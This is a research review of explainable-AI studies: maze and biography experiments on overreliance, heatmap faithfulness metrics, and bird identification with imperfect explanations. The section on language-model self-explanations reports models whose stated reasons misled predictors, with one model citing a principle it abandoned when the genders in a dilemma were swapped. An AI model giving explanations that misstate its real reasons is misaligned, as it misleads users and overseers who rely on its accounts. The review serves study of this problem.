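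Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and a right answer is worth 50 cents. Engaging is worthwhile if it takes less than 10 cents' worth of effort. A small maze that takes 2 cents' worth of effort to solve is worth solving with or without an explanation. A large maze that takes 30 cents' worth isn't worth solving, so without an explanation the user accepts whatever the AI proposes. If the AI draws its path on the large maze and tracing it takes 4 cents' worth of effort, the user will check it. If the AI describes the path in words and following them takes 15 cents' worth, the user will accept the answer without checking. If the reward rises to $2, the threshold becomes 40 cents and the large maze is worth solving even without an explanation.

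The formula slightly overstates the value of checking, because a user who catches an error still has to find the right answer. It also implies that users have less reason to check a more accurate AI. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the threshold in the example falls from 10 cents to half a cent, and even the drawn path is no longer worth tracing.

### Five studies with mazes

Each maze had four possible exits, one of them correct. The mazes were grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares, which the researchers called easy, medium and hard. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw a highlighted path to it. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

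The first study had 340 participants. The second had another 170, who received the path as written directions ("left, up, right, up"). In the fourth, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze. The table converts the published estimates into odds. For example, if two out of three people follow a wrong suggestion, the odds of following it are 2 to 1.

| Maze | Comparison | How many times higher the odds of following wrong advice were | 95% interval |
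|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Exit only, compared with highlighted path | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| Medium | Exit only, compared with highlighted path | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| Hard | Exit only, compared with highlighted path | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |
| Medium | Written directions, compared with highlighted path | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16.1 |
| Hard | Written directions, compared with highlighted path | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.1 |
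| Hard | 1 cent per maze, compared with 50 cents | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

Odds can make it hard to see how common a behaviour is. Coefficients in *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier account of the first study, imply approximate rates for a typical participant. On hard mazes, this person would follow about 67% of wrong suggestions without the highlighted path and 27% with it. On medium mazes, the rates would be about 20% and 9%, a difference that could be due to chance. On easy mazes, both would be below 1%.

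The result for easy mazes is weak support for the model. The researchers kept an easy maze only if all six test solvers got it right, so there was almost no overreliance for an explanation to reduce. The interval for easy mazes is also wide enough to include the effect found on hard ones. The study clearly shows that highlighted paths help on hard mazes, but it doesn't clearly show that they reduce the odds of an error by a larger factor there than on easy mazes.

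The comparison with written directions is better evidence for task fit. The directions described the same kind of path as the highlights, but people had to translate each word into a step on the maze. In an exploratory analysis, people with written directions followed wrong advice about as often as people with no explanation. So the same information helped as highlights but not as written directions, much as cognitive fit theory predicts.

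In a small exploratory study, the researchers tried to make errors as obvious as possible. For 16 people, the highlighting stopped where the path hit a wall. For another 15, it turned blue after the wall, and none of them followed a wrong suggestion. People evidently reject advice when they can see that it is wrong. But software that can detect where a path crosses a wall has already checked the answer and could reject it without a person.

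The last study measured how much people valued explanations. Its 76 participants repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning less for one with an explanation. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to estimate what the explanation was worth. On medium mazes, people would give up about 25 credits for a highlighted path but only about 7 for written directions. They would give up about 17 fewer credits for the highlighted path on easy mazes. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents, but their order matched the model's prediction.

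Highlighted paths also increased overall accuracy on hard mazes, so people were not simply rejecting more of the AI's advice, right or wrong. However, the researchers designed these explanations to be ideal, with a path that was valid whenever the AI was right and visibly broken whenever it was wrong. Vasconcelos says in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to check than doing the task itself.

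### When the hard part is choosing an answer

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) seem to have found the opposite in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. In their experiment, explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones.

The 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A classifier's answer appeared above the text, and 97 participants also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against that answer. The researchers focused on 14 biographies that the classifier got wrong. They chose ones where most people in a preliminary study had disagreed with the classifier, so that agreement with it in the main experiment would probably reflect its influence.

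To measure difficulty, they asked participants to label some of the biographies without any AI. If *m* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty score is

*d* = 1 − (*m* − 0.2) / 0.8.

The score is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when answers are spread evenly over the five jobs. The 14 biographies scored from 0.10, where 92% of people agreed, to 0.66, where about 47% did. A biography counts as easy if most people agree on an answer, even a wrong one.

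Overreliance rose steeply with difficulty. In the fitted model, the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about three times higher without highlights than with them, but the benefit of highlights shrank as decisions became harder. On the hardest biographies, people with highlights agreed with the classifier's errors slightly more often than people without them. Both the effect of highlights and its dependence on difficulty were narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.03 and p = 0.039).

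Other analyses of the same data were less clear. Participants' accuracy on these biographies showed a similar pattern, but the interaction with difficulty was not significant. The researchers also grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard, and measured how much more often people agreed with wrong answers with the AI than without it. At each difficulty level, this increase did not differ significantly between people with and without highlights. The analysis covered only wrong advice, so it cannot show whether highlights also made people reject right answers.

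### Why difficulty had opposite effects

Zhang and colleagues point out that the two experiments used different kinds of difficulty. A larger maze takes more effort to solve, but it always has one clear answer. The biographies all took roughly the same effort to read, and some were harder because more than one job seemed plausible. Zhang and colleagues call this decision difficulty and consider it closer to the difficulty of many real tasks. A difficult X-ray, for instance, may be no more complex than an easy one, but the diagnosis is less clear.

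A highlighted path through a 50 × 50 maze is longer than one through a 10 × 10 maze, but the user can still confirm that the exit is right by following the line and looking for walls, without solving the maze. In the terms of the model, a harder maze takes much more effort to solve but only slightly more to check with the path highlighted.

Suppose a biography describes someone who operates on patients and lectures at a university. The classifier labels the person a "professor" and highlights "university" and "lectures". The reader can see why, but to check the label they still have to decide whether "surgeon" fits better, which is the question they started with.

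| Task | Working out the answer | Checking it with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze, highlighted path | Easy | Easy |
| Large maze, highlighted path | Hard | Easy |
| Large maze, written directions | Hard | Hard |
| Clear biography, highlighted words | Easy | Easy |
| Ambiguous biography, highlighted words | Hard | Hard |

Highlighted paths reduced overreliance on large mazes, and highlighted words did not reduce it on ambiguous biographies. Both results fit the table, but the table does not explain why explanations helped with clear biographies and not with small mazes. One likely reason is that the clear biographies left more errors for the highlights to prevent. Almost nobody made mistakes on small mazes, whereas the classifier's wrong answers influenced people even on the clearest biographies.

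It is also unclear how the highlights prevented these errors. If readers could easily work out a person's job themselves, they did not need an explanation to check the classifier's answer. Perhaps a badly chosen highlight prompted them to look again, as when a classifier calls a schoolteacher a professor because of the word "research". Readers would then be using their intuition about the task to spot a bad reason, which they could do only if they already had a fairly clear idea of the right answer.

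### Verification as the test of fit

Fok and Weld illustrate what makes an answer easy to verify by comparing useful explanations with certificates in computer science. One example is the problem of deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. No known method is fast for every large network, but anyone given a colouring can check it by looking at each link once. The colouring is a certificate because it makes a "yes" easy to confirm, even though it may be hard to find.

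A highlighted path does the same for a maze, because checking it takes time in proportion to its length. The comparison is loose, since a computer can solve an ordinary maze quickly, but for a person, checking a path is easier than finding one. Explanations also share a limitation of certificates. Although a valid path proves that a maze has a way out, a broken path does not prove that there is none. The user learns only that this answer has no support and still has to solve the maze.

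Fok and Weld describe verification as a matter of degree. Tasks like mazes are at one end, and tasks whose outcome has nothing to do with the available information are at the other. Predicting reoffending, which depends partly on chance, lies somewhere between.

They also give two reasons why feature attributions rarely help, even though an attribution can sometimes expose a serious flaw:

- The AI can be wrong for a plausible reason. A classifier that calls a negative film review positive may highlight real praise for the special effects, and nothing looks amiss.
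- The AI can be right for a bad reason, which may lead the user to reject a correct answer. Even a user who avoids this mistake has to work out the answer from the beginning, so the explanation saves no effort.

To support the theory, Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether it led to complementary performance. An intermediate category held some results in which people with explanations outperformed both the AI and people working alone, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

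| Did the explanation allow verification? | Complementary performance | Complementary performance, but also without explanations | No complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The five successes include the mazes, quiz questions and questions answered from Wikipedia. The 21 failures include predictions of income, fraud and apartment prices, as well as both of Wang and Yin's tasks.

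The perfect match between verification and success is a reason for both confidence and caution. Fok and Weld classified the experiments themselves, after the results were known, and some cases could have gone either way. Two of the experiments asked multiple-choice questions about long texts and gave written rationales, yet they appear on opposite sides of the table. People could interact with the AI in the successful one, which may have made checking easier, but a reader who did not know the results might not have classified the two differently. The success of the maze studies is also less certain than it appears in the table, because Vasconcelos and colleagues compared accuracy with and without the highlighted path but did not test whether people with the path did better than people working alone.

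### Whether the AI's actual reasons matter

Fok and Weld's view that faithfulness is "largely irrelevant" to single decisions follows from this theory. They add that earlier experiments found no significant difference in decision performance between explanations read directly from simple models and post-hoc explanations of complex ones.

The maze studies are a strong counterexample to the claim that explanations must always be faithful to be useful. The AI was simulated. Researchers chose the exits and drew the paths, so there was no AI computation for the explanations to be faithful to. The paths still helped people catch errors, because anyone can check a path without knowing where it came from. A real system could guess the exit by a crude shortcut and have a separate program draw a path to it, and tracing that path would be just as good a check.

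However, the argument holds only if the explanation lets users verify the answer, and Fok and Weld believe that most explanations do not. In one of their examples, an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung, which should make a user suspicious. But if the highlighting is unfaithful, the user may reject a sound diagnosis. So faithfulness matters more when users can only judge the AI's reasons than when they can check the answer itself. Calling faithfulness "largely irrelevant" is accurate for highlighted maze paths but too strong for the kind of explanation that researchers have tested most.

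Beyond single decisions, Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help developers debug an AI or predict whether it will keep working on new kinds of data. For example, a developer who wants to know whether a mushroom classifier will fail on photographs without baskets needs to know which features the classifier actually uses. A convincing description of the gills wouldn't help if the classifier relies on the baskets instead.

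### Whether fit can be judged before the results

Task fit would still be a circular condition if, in practice, researchers could recognise it only from the results.

The maze studies partly answer this objection, because Vasconcelos and colleagues registered most of their hypotheses in advance. The results supported nine of the 11 registered hypotheses. The prediction about written directions was a particularly good test, because the researchers named the form of explanation that would do worse before anyone had tried it. One of the two unsupported hypotheses was that highlighted paths would reduce overreliance on medium mazes. The researchers suggest that medium mazes were not hard enough, which may be true, but they had no independent measure of how hard a maze needed to be.

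Two earlier studies by the same team are a bigger problem for the theory. Participants answered questions using Wikipedia text, with one paragraph in the easy version and five in the hard version. The explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text, much like Fok and Weld's own example of an explanation that allows verification. Vasconcelos and colleagues report in the earlier paper that the results for all their hypotheses were far from statistical significance, and that they stopped both studies before reaching the planned number of participants.

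The researchers concluded afterwards that the hard version had been too easy, because people could skim five paragraphs for key words. Participants' comments support this. In one of the two studies, at least 7 of the 17 people who had the hard version without explanations said that they had skimmed, scanned or searched the text. The researchers had first assumed that explanations add effort to easy tasks, but later decided that explanations do not reduce the effort. The new account is reasonable, and studies that stop early are only weak evidence against a theory. But the researchers could not tell in advance whether a task as simple as searching a few paragraphs met the conditions of their theory.

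The account is even more flexible when applied to other researchers' experiments. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations failed to reduce overreliance both when people judged the sentiment of reviews and when they answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the first task was too easy and that the explanations for the second were too complicated. Without a measurement of effort, one of these two reasons could be given for almost any failure.

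Zhang and colleagues also interpreted their results in terms of verification. They had expected highlights to make no difference to easy decisions, because people could manage those alone, and to increase overreliance on hard ones. Instead, the main effect was on easy decisions, which the verification theory would not have led them to expect.

Fok and Weld make some testable predictions. They expect that highlighting 90% of a path through a maze would still help, because it removes most of the work. They also describe a harder task, in which a maze has three exits and the user must say which is closest to the start. They predict that showing only the path to the AI's chosen exit would not produce complementary performance, since the user would still have to find the other two routes, but that showing the shortest path to each exit would. The last prediction seems doubtful. A user can compare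 the lengths of three paths but cannot see whether each is really the shortest one to its exit, so the explanation would not reveal a shortcut the AI had missed.

Researchers could make the condition testable by measuring effort separately. Before the main experiment, one group could solve the tasks alone while another used the explanations to check answers. The researchers could compare how long each group took and how often it succeeded, then predict which explanations would help a new group of people who were free to accept the AI's answer without checking it. If explanations that made checking much easier did not reduce overreliance, that would be evidence against the theory. Zhang and colleagues' difficulty score shows that part of this is practical, because it came from decisions that people made without AI. However, it measures how hard the decision is, not how much the explanation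 helps people check it.

Prices such as those in the last maze study are a less reliable substitute. People would pay for a highlighted path on medium mazes, where its effect on overreliance was uncertain, but they may have done so to finish sooner.

### Effort that users are willing to make

An explanation that makes checking easy can still fail to help, because the user may not look at it. The maze studies point to this problem, since people followed fewer wrong suggestions when 50 cents was at stake instead of 1 cent, even though the mazes were no easier and the explanations no better.

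Cognitive forcing is meant to make people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by delaying the AI's advice or requiring users to commit to their own answer first. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested a gentler version, in which the AI gives only part of its explanation and the user has to supply the rest. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone received a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

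Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This order suggests that reducing effort mattered more than making people think harder. If thinking harder had mattered more, partial explanations might have done best, since they require the most thought. The results also fit Fok and Weld's prediction that 90% of a path would still be useful.

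The better evidence for engagement in these experiments is that people with a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking, benefited more from the explanations. The maze studies give only mixed support for this. Need for cognition did not change the effect of highlighted paths on hard mazes. On medium mazes, the gap between people with and without explanations narrowed as need for cognition rose, but the researchers found this only in an unplanned analysis.

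*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several stronger forms of forcing with 199 participants and found less overreliance than with simple explanations. But participants also accepted less of the AI's correct advice and, as Vasconcelos and colleagues note, overall performance did not differ significantly as a result. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. In the cost-benefit model, forcing means that following the AI takes more effort whether the AI is right or wrong, while a highlighted path makes it easier to check whether the AI is right.

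Forcing devices may achieve little when users have nothing to check the AI's recommendation against. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing devices failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. However long people think about the decision, they cannot verify at the time whether a patient will become violent.

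## Faithfulness: predicting a classifier from accurate and inaccurate heatmaps

Users often cannot check an answer, as in the psychiatric cases, so faithfulness can matter even if Fok and Weld are right that it matters little when users can check. To find out how much worse users do when an explanation misrepresents the model, researchers need to measure how faithful the explanation is, and they have no agreed way to do so.

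### Two ways to score a heatmap

The most common approach is to remove the inputs that a heatmap marks as important and see how the model's output changes. Suppose a model reads a heart trace and is 95% confident that the rhythm is abnormal. If someone blanks out the ten moments that the heatmap scores highest, the model's confidence falls to 40%. If they blank out the ten lowest-scoring moments instead, it falls only to 90%. The heatmap has therefore done well at separating the moments that mattered from those that didn't. One measure of this kind, the degradation score, averages the difference over many steps:

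*D* = (1/*m*) Σ [*p*_low(*i*) − *p*_high(*i*)]

Here *p*_low(*i*) is the model's confidence after the *i* lowest-scoring inputs are removed, *p*_high(*i*) is its confidence after the *i* highest-scoring inputs are removed, and *m* is the number of steps. The score runs from −1 to 1. In the heart example, the tenth step contributes 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50.

The other approach is to compare the highlights with a cause the researchers already know. They usually create the data themselves, for example by hiding a bump in a random curve and labelling the curve according to the bump. If the bump covers 30 points and the heatmap highlights 30 points, 21 of them on the bump, the overlap is 70%.

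### Why the scores disagree

Heatmaps often do well on one kind of score but not the other, although a good heatmap should do well on both. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) scored the same heatmaps both ways on eight sets of artificial curves. Each set had two classes, which differed in the strength or length of a single pattern. The heatmaps scored better on overlap for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of the eight sets, and better on removal for the other class in six. Correlations between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

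Such conflicts can arise because a model may not use the cause that the researchers had in mind. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the features that determine the right label from the features that influence the model's prediction. For the mushroom app that relies on baskets, a heatmap of the basket would have no overlap with the mushroom, but removing the basket would change the app's answer, so only the removal score would show that the heatmap is faithful. A model may also need just part of the intended pattern, such as the moment when a curve jumps to a new level. An accurate heatmap would then mark only the jump and get a low overlap score.

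Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, raise a related objection to scoring every model's explanations against the same answer key. Two models can reach the same answer for different reasons, so their correct explanations can differ. They note that researchers often approve a heatmap for marking the "correct" part of an image, whether or not the model used that part.

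Removal scores also have problems. A photograph with the gills blacked out looks unlike the training images, so the model's answer may change because the picture is strange rather than because the gills are missing. The score also depends on what the researchers replace the gills with, such as black, grey or random noise. And if the model can recognise the species from either the cap or the gills, removing only the gills may not change its answer, even though it normally uses both.

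The disagreement extends beyond these two approaches. *DocXEval* (2026), a comparison of explanation methods for models that read documents, found that two of its faithfulness measures did not correlate with any of the others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites earlier work in which the method ranked highest by one measure often ranked last by another, and recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree. If a developer reports only one score, the heatmap may therefore be faithful in that sense but not in another.

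### Early comparisons with human performance

Two studies from 2021 tested explanation methods with people and found no clear link between a method's score and how useful its explanations were. Developers often choose between methods by these scores, assuming that a better score means a more useful explanation.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether a classifier had correctly labelled photographs, some of everyday objects and animals and others of dog breeds. They then correlated people's accuracy with three scores for the heatmaps. The highest correlation was 0.22, for one heatmap method on the everyday photographs, and the correlations for dogs were close to zero.

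However, all three scores measured how well a heatmap matched a box drawn by a person around the object. This tests whether highlighting the object helps people, not whether highlighting the classifier's reasons does. People could also recognise many of the objects without help. In one condition, the heatmaps came from a separate program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier. People did about as well with these heatmaps as with those meant to explain the classifier's answer.

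Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, came closer to testing faithfulness. They collected data from 1,150 people using forward simulation, in which people try to predict a model's output. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some saw heatmaps while they studied, but nobody saw them during the tests, so people could not read the answer off the heatmap.

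The results varied by task. One classifier was meant to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. By the last test, people who had studied without heatmaps correctly predicted 62.9% of its answers, and those who had used the best heatmap method correctly predicted 84.1%. Heatmaps also helped people predict a leaf classifier, but not a classifier that often confused two species of fox.

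Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness with a removal score and found that the score did not predict which heatmaps helped. On the husky and leaf tasks, the least useful methods were among those with the best scores. The researchers explain the fox result by saying that heatmaps show which part of an image a classifier uses but not what it detects there. If the heatmap marks the ears of both species, people still do not know which ear shape the classifier associates with which fox.

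These results do not show that faithfulness is irrelevant. Each task had only six heatmap methods to compare, and they differed in appearance and complexity as well as faithfulness. The removal score may also have been a poor measure of faithfulness. One comparison in the husky experiment suggests that faithfulness matters, at least in a crude sense. People who saw a heatmap of visually striking areas, made without reference to the classifier, scored 61.4%, slightly below those who saw no heatmap.

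### Curves with a known cause

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, chose how faithful each explanation would be, so they did not have to measure it. Other researchers had compared correct explanations with deliberately wrong ones, but in tasks that people could partly do by eye, such as bird identification. Baer and colleagues wanted explanations with several degrees of accuracy and a task in which nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

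They generated curves of 200 points that wandered up and down at random, and in each curve they hid a peak or a valley that covered 30 points. A simulated AI assigned curves with a hidden peak to Class A and those with a hidden valley to Class B. Because the random part of each curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, people could not easily pick out the hidden one.

Each heatmap highlighted a stretch of the curve but did not show whether that stretch was a peak or a valley, so participants had to work out the rule themselves. The researchers varied the heatmaps' accuracy by sliding the highlighted area to one side, so that it overlapped the hidden feature by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike. This is the overlap approach to faithfulness, except that the researchers knew for certain which feature the "AI" used.

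All 200 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and each saw heatmaps of only one accuracy level. They predicted the AI's answer for 20 training curves, with feedback after each one, and then for 20 test curves without feedback. Guessing would give an average of .5.

| Overlap with the true feature | Participants | Mean accuracy on the test | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
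| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Participants' predictions were 14.6 percentage points less accurate with heatmaps at 70% overlap than with perfect heatmaps, and 16.5 points less accurate at 55%. Both differences were statistically significant. Since the groups differed only in where the highlighting fell, this is good evidence that a heatmap's accuracy can affect how well people learn to predict a model.

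The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The researchers had decided in advance that a loss of ten points, or two extra errors in 20 curves, would be large enough to matter. The observed loss was 6.6 points, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The data are therefore compatible with both a serious loss and no loss, and do not show that heatmaps can be 15% wrong without harming users.

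Going from 70% to 55% heatmaps lowered people's accuracy by only 1.9 points, and the researchers could rule out a loss as large as ten. They suggest a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which further inaccuracy in the heatmaps makes little difference. But people with 70% heatmaps were already close to guessing, so their accuracy could not fall much further. The drops from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% were similar, at 6.6 and 8.1 points, which would also fit a steady decline that stops at chance.

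### A perfect heatmap was not enough

Few of the 51 participants with perfect heatmaps scored near their group's average of .690. Their scores fell into two clusters, one well above chance and one near it. Twenty-three of them predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly, which someone guessing would do about once in 170 attempts. Nobody with 70% or 55% heatmaps got more than 15 right. Less accurate heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI well, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

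After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Only 14 of the 51 with perfect heatmaps named the peaks and valleys. Twelve of those 14 were among the 23 high scorers. Of the other 11 high scorers, nine described a different pattern and two described none.

It is unclear what those 11 people had learned, though luck is unlikely to explain so many high scores. They may have learned to associate certain shapes with each class without being able to describe them, since abstract curves are hard to put into words. They might also have used the heatmap successfully despite having a mistaken theory of the AI. The researchers cannot tell these possibilities apart from one open-ended question, and they may have misclassified some very short answers.

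Naming the rule was also a poor predictor of performance with slightly inaccurate heatmaps. In the 85% group, 17 people named it, but only eight of them got at least 16 curves right. The other nine may have known what to look for but looked in the wrong place.

Across all four groups, 23 people described only the highlighting, for example by saying that the AI focused on the "hot areas". The position of the highlighting was unrelated to the class, so they could not have worked out the answer from it. These participants had trouble with the format of the explanation, which more faithful heatmaps would not fix.

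People were also poor judges of whether they understood the AI. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how it worked. With 70% and 55% heatmaps, 40% and 37% still agreed, although their predictions were little better than guesses. A developer who relied on satisfaction surveys could easily miss most of the harm from inaccurate heatmaps.

### Predicting a classifier is not deciding whether to trust it

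Participants in this experiment tried to predict the AI's answers and did not receive advice from it. The results therefore show whether they understood its behaviour, not whether they would have relied on it appropriately. Understanding a model could help with this, but people may still follow it too often or lack the knowledge to see that its rule is bad.

The simulated AI was also always right. In the notation that Chen, Feng and colleagues use, *f* and *g* were the same, so anyone who learned the AI's rule also learned the correct rule for the task. A perfect heatmap was both faithful to the AI and true of the curve. The experiment therefore cannot show which kind of correctness helped people, or whether they would notice that an AI had learned a bad rule.

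The husky experiment partly fills this gap. Its classifier used the background and was wrong on half the images participants saw, yet heatmaps still helped people predict its answers. Accurate heatmaps can evidently teach people about a model that has learned the wrong thing. Someone who knows that a classifier uses snow should be wary when it labels a dog in the snow a wolf, but Colin and colleagues did not test whether people would act on that knowledge.

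The curve experiment also had no comparison group without a heatmap, so we do not know whether a 70% heatmap is worse than none or merely useless. It may have contained too little information or drawn attention to the wrong part of the curve. Real heatmaps can also go wrong in more complicated ways than shifting to one side, and real models rarely follow a rule as simple as the one in this experiment.

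No participant could have had domain expertise in these curves, yet accurate heatmaps helped some of them predict the AI. This fits Chen, Feng and colleagues' argument that explanations can improve people's understanding of a model even when they know nothing about the task. But faithfulness was not enough for most people with perfect heatmaps to understand the model well, since 28 of the 51 got fewer than 16 curves right.

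### Explanations written by language models

A language model usually explains itself in sentences, which researchers cannot lay over the input and score for overlap. Some researchers have instead planted a misleading hint in a question and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this test becomes less informative as models improve, because better models are less likely to be misled by the hint. They propose forward simulation instead, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

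Suppose a model classifies a patient as having heart disease or not, and gives an explanation with its answer. A second model, the predictor, receives the patient's details and the answer. It then receives the details of another patient, who differs in one or two respects, such as age and blood pressure, and predicts the first model's answer for that patient. The predictor does this once without the explanation and once with it.

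If *A*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and *A*₁ is its accuracy with them, the normalised simulatability gain is

*G* = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

*G* is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanations deliver. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, it has gained 6 of a possible 20 points, so *G* is 30%. *G* is 100% if the explanations make every prediction correct, zero if they make no difference, and negative if they make predictions worse.

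Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, employment, bank marketing and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The gain varied widely by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes. The conclusion held when they used reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

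An explanation can produce a positive gain without describing the computation behind the answer. For example, an explanation that links chest pain and age to heart disease may help the predictor simply because those are sensible things to consider. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one for the same answer from a model in a different family. Gains from a model's own explanations averaged 30.2% to 35.9%, depending on the family, compared with 28.0% to 33.2% from the substitutes.

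Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside model lacks. This advantage was consistent but small, at 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. About nine-tenths of the gain from explanations remained when they came from a model with no access to the original model's workings. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on a model reporting on itself, so the full gain is a generous estimate of how faithful its explanations are.

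Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong prediction. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest models and about 7% for models that were at the frontier in early 2026. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

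Some predictions fail because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, rather than because of a flaw in the explanation. For one model with a gain of 35.6%, the researchers estimated that even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached only 77.8%. Randomness therefore explains some, but less than half, of the shortfall.

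The predictors in these tests were language models, which may read explanations more patiently than people do or notice different details. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with both people and models. The 28 human participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, a normalised gain of about 5%. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model predictor and 30 for a weaker one, although those averages cover more explanations than the people saw.

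Two points is a small improvement, and Hong and Roth acknowledge that their study was too small to measure such effects well. The explanations had a much larger effect on participants' confidence, which rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Participants did best when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. In other cases, a plausible detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, but it did not.

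## All three conditions in one experiment: identifying birds

Nobody could have expertise in the random curves that Baer and colleagues used, so their experiment could not compare experts with novices. Birds suit that comparison better, because some people can name a warbler at a glance and others cannot tell it from a sparrow.

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 136 people to identify birds with help from an AI whose explanations did not always match its answers. Spitzer and colleagues' 2025 paper, which examined expertise and correctness together, further analyzes the same experiment. Both papers report 83 experts and 53 non-experts, the same test scores to two decimal places and the same accuracy after advice, so they count as one piece of evidence. The 2024 paper also examines whether confident wording changed how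 people used the explanations, while the 2025 paper examines whether people's preference for words or pictures mattered.

### Sorting the participants and the explanations

The researchers recruited through birding and conservation groups, and through a survey platform where they selected people working with nature, science or animals, so even the non-experts probably had some interest in wildlife. Everyone first tried to identify six birds. Three were common, such as the herring gull, and three were hard, such as the female hooded warbler, which looks quite unlike the male. A clustering algorithm then split the participants into experts and non-experts according to how well they had named the families and species. Experts averaged 83.84% on this test and non-experts 38.99%.

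A test measures expertise better than self-ratings, which Wang and Yin used in their pilot. But this test was short, with only six birds. Only 45 of the 136 participants worked mainly in biology, conservation or the environment, so "expert" here means someone who is good at identifying birds, often as a hobby.

In the main task, each participant saw photographs of 12 birds. For each bird, they named the species, clicked to reveal the AI's answer and explanation, and then named the species again, all without feedback. For 69 participants, the explanation was a sentence describing the bird, for example as having a yellow belly, a striped breast and a grey head. The other 67 saw the three photographs from the AI's training data that a program rated most similar to the bird. These photographs had no captions, so participants had to recognise the species themselves.

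The researchers counted an explanation as correct if it matched the species the AI named, even when the AI was wrong. They checked the sentences against a field guide. A set of three images counted as correct if all three showed the named species, and as incorrect if at least two did not. Each participant saw three birds for each pairing of advice and explanation.

| AI's answer | Explanation | What the three similar images showed |
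|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | The species the AI named |
| Right | Incorrect | For a Nashville warbler, a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart |
| Wrong | Correct | The species the AI wrongly named |
| Wrong | Incorrect | For a Tennessee warbler that the AI called an orange-crowned warbler, three Tennessee warblers |

In the last example, the "incorrect" explanation shows the user the right answer.

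### Correct images made wrong answers convincing

The clearest result is for experts who saw images and had named the bird correctly before the AI gave a wrong answer. Their RSR, the percentage of times they kept their own answer, was 57% when the images were incorrect but only 29% when the images were correct (p < 0.001). With text, RSR was nine points higher for correct explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

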